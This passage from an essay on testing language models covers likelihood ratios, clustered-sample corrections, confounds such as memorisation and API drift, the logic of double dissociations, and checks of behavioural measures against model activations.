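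Intuition is a poor guide to which input will be most informative. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) describes software that chooses which sequence of coin flips to show people in an experiment. In one comparison, four heads in a row was among the least informative sequences and alternating heads and tails the most informative. In a comparison of three models, four heads became one of the best choices. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) reports a similar surprise in a task where people choose between options that pay out at different rates. The best designs included options that always or never paid, because random payouts obscured the strategies the researchers wanted to tell apart. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) uses an optimiser to find stimuli on which candidate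 models of people's judgments about faces disagree.

### Scoring twenty answers

Suppose the model answers 18 of 20 different test texts correctly. The likelihood ratio compares how probable those answers are under each account:

$$\frac{0.9^{18} \times 0.1^{2}}{0.6^{18} \times 0.4^{2}} = 1.5^{18} \times 0.25^{2} \approx 1478 \times 0.0625 \approx 92$$

The result favours the per-box account by about 92 to 1. Each correct answer multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and each wrong one divides it by 4. With 15 correct answers, the result would favour the global account by about 2.3 to 1.

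The ratio compares only these two accounts. Four correct answers out of 20 would overwhelmingly favour the global account, but they would fit both accounts badly, so the tester should look for another explanation.

Real predictions are ranges. Tang and colleagues' two models wrongly dropped the second pill at very different rates, so the global account can't give an exact figure for a model that nobody has tested. Suppose it allows any accuracy from 40 to 80 percent, the per-box account allows 80 to 100 percent, and all values within each range are equally likely. The tester then averages over each range:

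$$\frac{\frac{1}{0.2}\int_{0.8}^{1} p^{18}(1-p)^2\,dp}{\frac{1}{0.4}\int_{0.4}^{0.8} p^{18}(1-p)^2\,dp} \approx 9$$

The evidence has weakened from 92:1 to about 9:1. If the global account allowed up to 90 percent, the ratio would be about 3:1. Anyone who saw the 18 correct answers first could be tempted to stretch the range this way, so the tester should fix it before seeing the results.

The calculation also assumes 20 independent answers. If the tester sampled one text 20 times and the model always answered that text the same way, the 20 answers would count as one, and a correct one would favour the per-box account by only 1.5 to 1. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect:

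$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of samples per text and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same text. With four texts, five samples each and a correlation of 0.5, the 20 answers count as about 6.7 independent ones, and the ratio of 92 falls to roughly 4.5.

The correction can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, used 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation within prompts was only 0.171, but it reduced the sample to the equivalent of about 1,716 independent responses and made uncorrected confidence intervals about 2.3 times too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for such clusters. According to *GYROval* (2026), these can still be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters, so using a hundred different texts is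 much better than using five texts with 20 samples each.

Sampling one text repeatedly measures how the model's answers to it vary, which is what a fork measures. In Huang and colleagues' number game, the estimated rates fluctuated with fewer than 50 runs and settled after about 150. A tester who samples each text several times should publish the counts for each text. Anthropic once reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts after sampling five responses per prompt, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that readers can't recover the rate per response from those figures.

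### Confounds

Several problems can look like a failure, or a success, at keeping state. The table gives those that extra conditions can usually detect.

| Confound | How it could mislead in the boxes test | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the task | It lists what Box 0 holds, or only what the text added | Score the same answers under each likely misreading |
| The model does not try | It gives short or irrelevant answers to every question | Include very easy texts and report the share of answers in the requested form |
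| The model has memorised puzzles | It knows published texts, or has learned from them that a removed object never appears elsewhere | Generate new texts with random contents |
| The model reasons out of sight | It lists every box before answering | Compare reasoning settings and record the number of reasoning tokens |

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, another version of their counting study, Dai and Fan (2026) report an extreme case of a model not doing the task. They excluded a safety classifier because it replied "safe" to every prompt, including prompts with nothing to count.

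A model's favoured answers are hard to spot because they look like valid ones. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probabilities that open models give to each number when asked for a random one. The most likely number from 1 to 10 was 7 in 28 of 33 tests of instruction-tuned models, and from 1 to 5 it was 3 in 30 of 33. These models almost never chose multiples of ten. But Dai and Fan found that when models lose count of a long sequence, their wrong answers are often round numbers. Because the favourite depends on the question, a tester should ask the same question with nothing to track, see which answers the model prefers, and design the real test so that the correct answers are usually different.

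Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Dai and Fan rescanned ten models five times each. Only one of the ten applies a temperature of zero, and it had the widest spread of counting capacities, from 370 to 424. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and saw its log-probabilities fluctuate. They attribute such changes partly to other customers' requests in the same batch and partly to differences in hardware. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Identical requests are therefore most likely to get different answers when the model is split between answers, and a tester should repeat even a zero-temperature fork.

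The model behind a service can also change during an experiment. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for over four months and found at least 36 likely changes. Their method compares average log-probabilities for one output token, and in tests on open models it could detect a single step of further training. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes finding inputs whose answers shift visibly when the model changes slightly, and sending them regularly. A tester who alternates conditions and repeats a few such inputs each day can notice a model change before mistaking its effects for those of the manipulation.

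Token encoding matters for both the input and the score. Because a change of separator can shift a model's counting capacity severalfold, a tester should repeat a result with other object names and punctuation. Someone scoring with log-probabilities also has to add up the different ways of writing an answer. Ansari used

$$P(n) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

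where $v$ runs over two spellings of the number, with and without a space in front, which are often different tokens. Without the stop term, the probability of answering "1" would include some of the probability of answering "17". Reasoning can spoil this measurement too. Qwen3-0.6B almost always begins its reply by opening a reasoning block, which left a total probability of about $6 \times 10^{-15}$ for a number at that position until Ansari switched reasoning off.

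### Single and double dissociations

Turning reasoning on let most models follow much longer lists of swaps but barely changed how far they could count. This is a single dissociation, in which a manipulation affects one task but not another. It could simply mean that one task is easier to improve. A double dissociation also needs a manipulation that affects counting but not swap tracking. Replacing commas with section signs would qualify if it shortened a model's counting range without changing how well it tracked swaps.

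Neuropsychologists use this kind of evidence to study how the mind is organised. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes the patient HM, who could repeat six digits after brain surgery but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, had a head injury and could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. KF's case undermined the leading model of the time, in which information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory.

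A single system can produce opposite patterns. Suppose mild damage to it leaves scores of 95 percent on one task and 70 on another, while severe damage leaves 10 and 30. The mildly damaged patient does better on the first task than on the second, and the severely damaged patient does the reverse, although only the amount of damage differs. To rule out this explanation, Davies follows the psychologist Tim Shallice in requiring that each patient outperform the other on one of the tasks. Here the mildly damaged patient does better on both. Making a text longer can act like damage to a language model, so the tester should keep length the same when comparing manipulations.

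Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns and another who is allergic to peanuts. Each can eat the food the other can't, but people don't digest the two foods with separate systems. Chater adds that people may have a back-up method for only one task. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard with it. Similarly, written reasoning gives language models a back-up method for swaps but seldom for counting identical letters. The difference between swaps and counting may therefore reflect what the model can recover from the text, rather than separate mechanisms within a single pass.

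Double dissociations can also appear by chance. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (reissued in 2022), found apparent ones in a network with a single mechanism, and argue that they were the tails of a bell curve. A tester who tries dozens of manipulations and reports the best pair runs the same risk. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system that researchers damaged systematically, and concludes that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's modules. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Van Orden, Pennington and Stone make the more basic objection that the method assumes the mind consists of modules.

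Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, analyse a stronger pattern called a reversed association, in which scores on two tasks move together between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. A single process can't produce this if each score only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the process becomes more efficient. But the pattern doesn't prove that two processes are independent. Suppose a score is $p_1 + p_2$, and $p_2$ always equals $-p_1^2$. The score is then $p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and falls afterwards, although it depends only on $p_1$.

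The assumption that scores change in only one direction is doubtful for language models. Reasoning raised counting capacity by 64 and 113 percent in two of the open models Dai and Fan tested, but lowered it by 40 percent in another, which recounted the items in groups and ran out of space.

Davies replies to such objections that a double dissociation doesn't need to be a proof. Like other scientific evidence, it supports whichever theory explains it best. Despite the objections, Chater accepts that even a single dissociation can strongly constrain theories when whole classes of them can't reproduce it, as happened with KF. Whether an account predicted the dissociation beforehand therefore matters more to a tester than whether the dissociation is single or double.

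One part of this is easier with language models, because a tester can apply both manipulations to the same model and undo them, whereas neuropsychologists have to assume that two patients' minds had the same structure before their injuries. But a change to the prompt can alter everything the model computes afterwards, so it doesn't disable one component as an injury might.

### Checking a behavioural readout against activations

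Researchers can use open models to check how much a test from outputs alone recovers. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did this for word meanings in *From Associations to Activations*. They collected more than 17.5 million answers about 5,000 common English nouns from eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

In the forced-choice task, a model saw a noun and 16 candidates and had to pick the two most closely related to it. Each noun was the cue in 313 trials, so that it appeared with every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model produced five words of its own for each noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. They treated two nouns as similar if the model gave similar answers for both. They then measured how similar the nouns' activations were at each layer and calculated how well the two sets of similarities matched.

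| Source of the similarity estimates | Average correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

Forced choice recovered much more than free association, probably because it made the model compare every noun with the same set of words. Tests of task state may also benefit from fixed answer options. But a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in the activations' similarities, compared with about 55 percent for other models' activations.

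Schiekiera and colleagues also tried to predict the similarities for held-out nouns. The older word representations and the other models' activations explained 56.9 percent of the variation, and adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7 percent. The model's answers therefore contained a little information specific to that model. They also took many trials to collect, about 1.6 million per model for the forced-choice task.

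Schiekiera and colleagues say that their protocol applies in principle to closed models. Their results support a weaker claim, that a closed model's forced choices probably reflect some of its internal word similarities. The results don't show how accurately the protocol would estimate those similarities for any particular closed model, and averaging the activations of open models might well give a better estimate. The study is also correlational, and it covers word meanings, which are fixed by training, whereas task state changes as the model reads.

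Researchers can validate a test of task state only on open models whose mechanism they already know. The compression test would be a poor test for a coherent map, because the taxi model often failed it even though Beckmann and colleagues found a good map in its activations. Suppose that another test came out positive for nine of ten open models that carry a running summary and for two of ten that don't. A positive result from a closed model would then multiply the odds that it carries one by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, but only if the closed model resembled the open ones in the relevant ways. Models from the same family should also count as less than separate cases, just as repeated samples from one prompt do.
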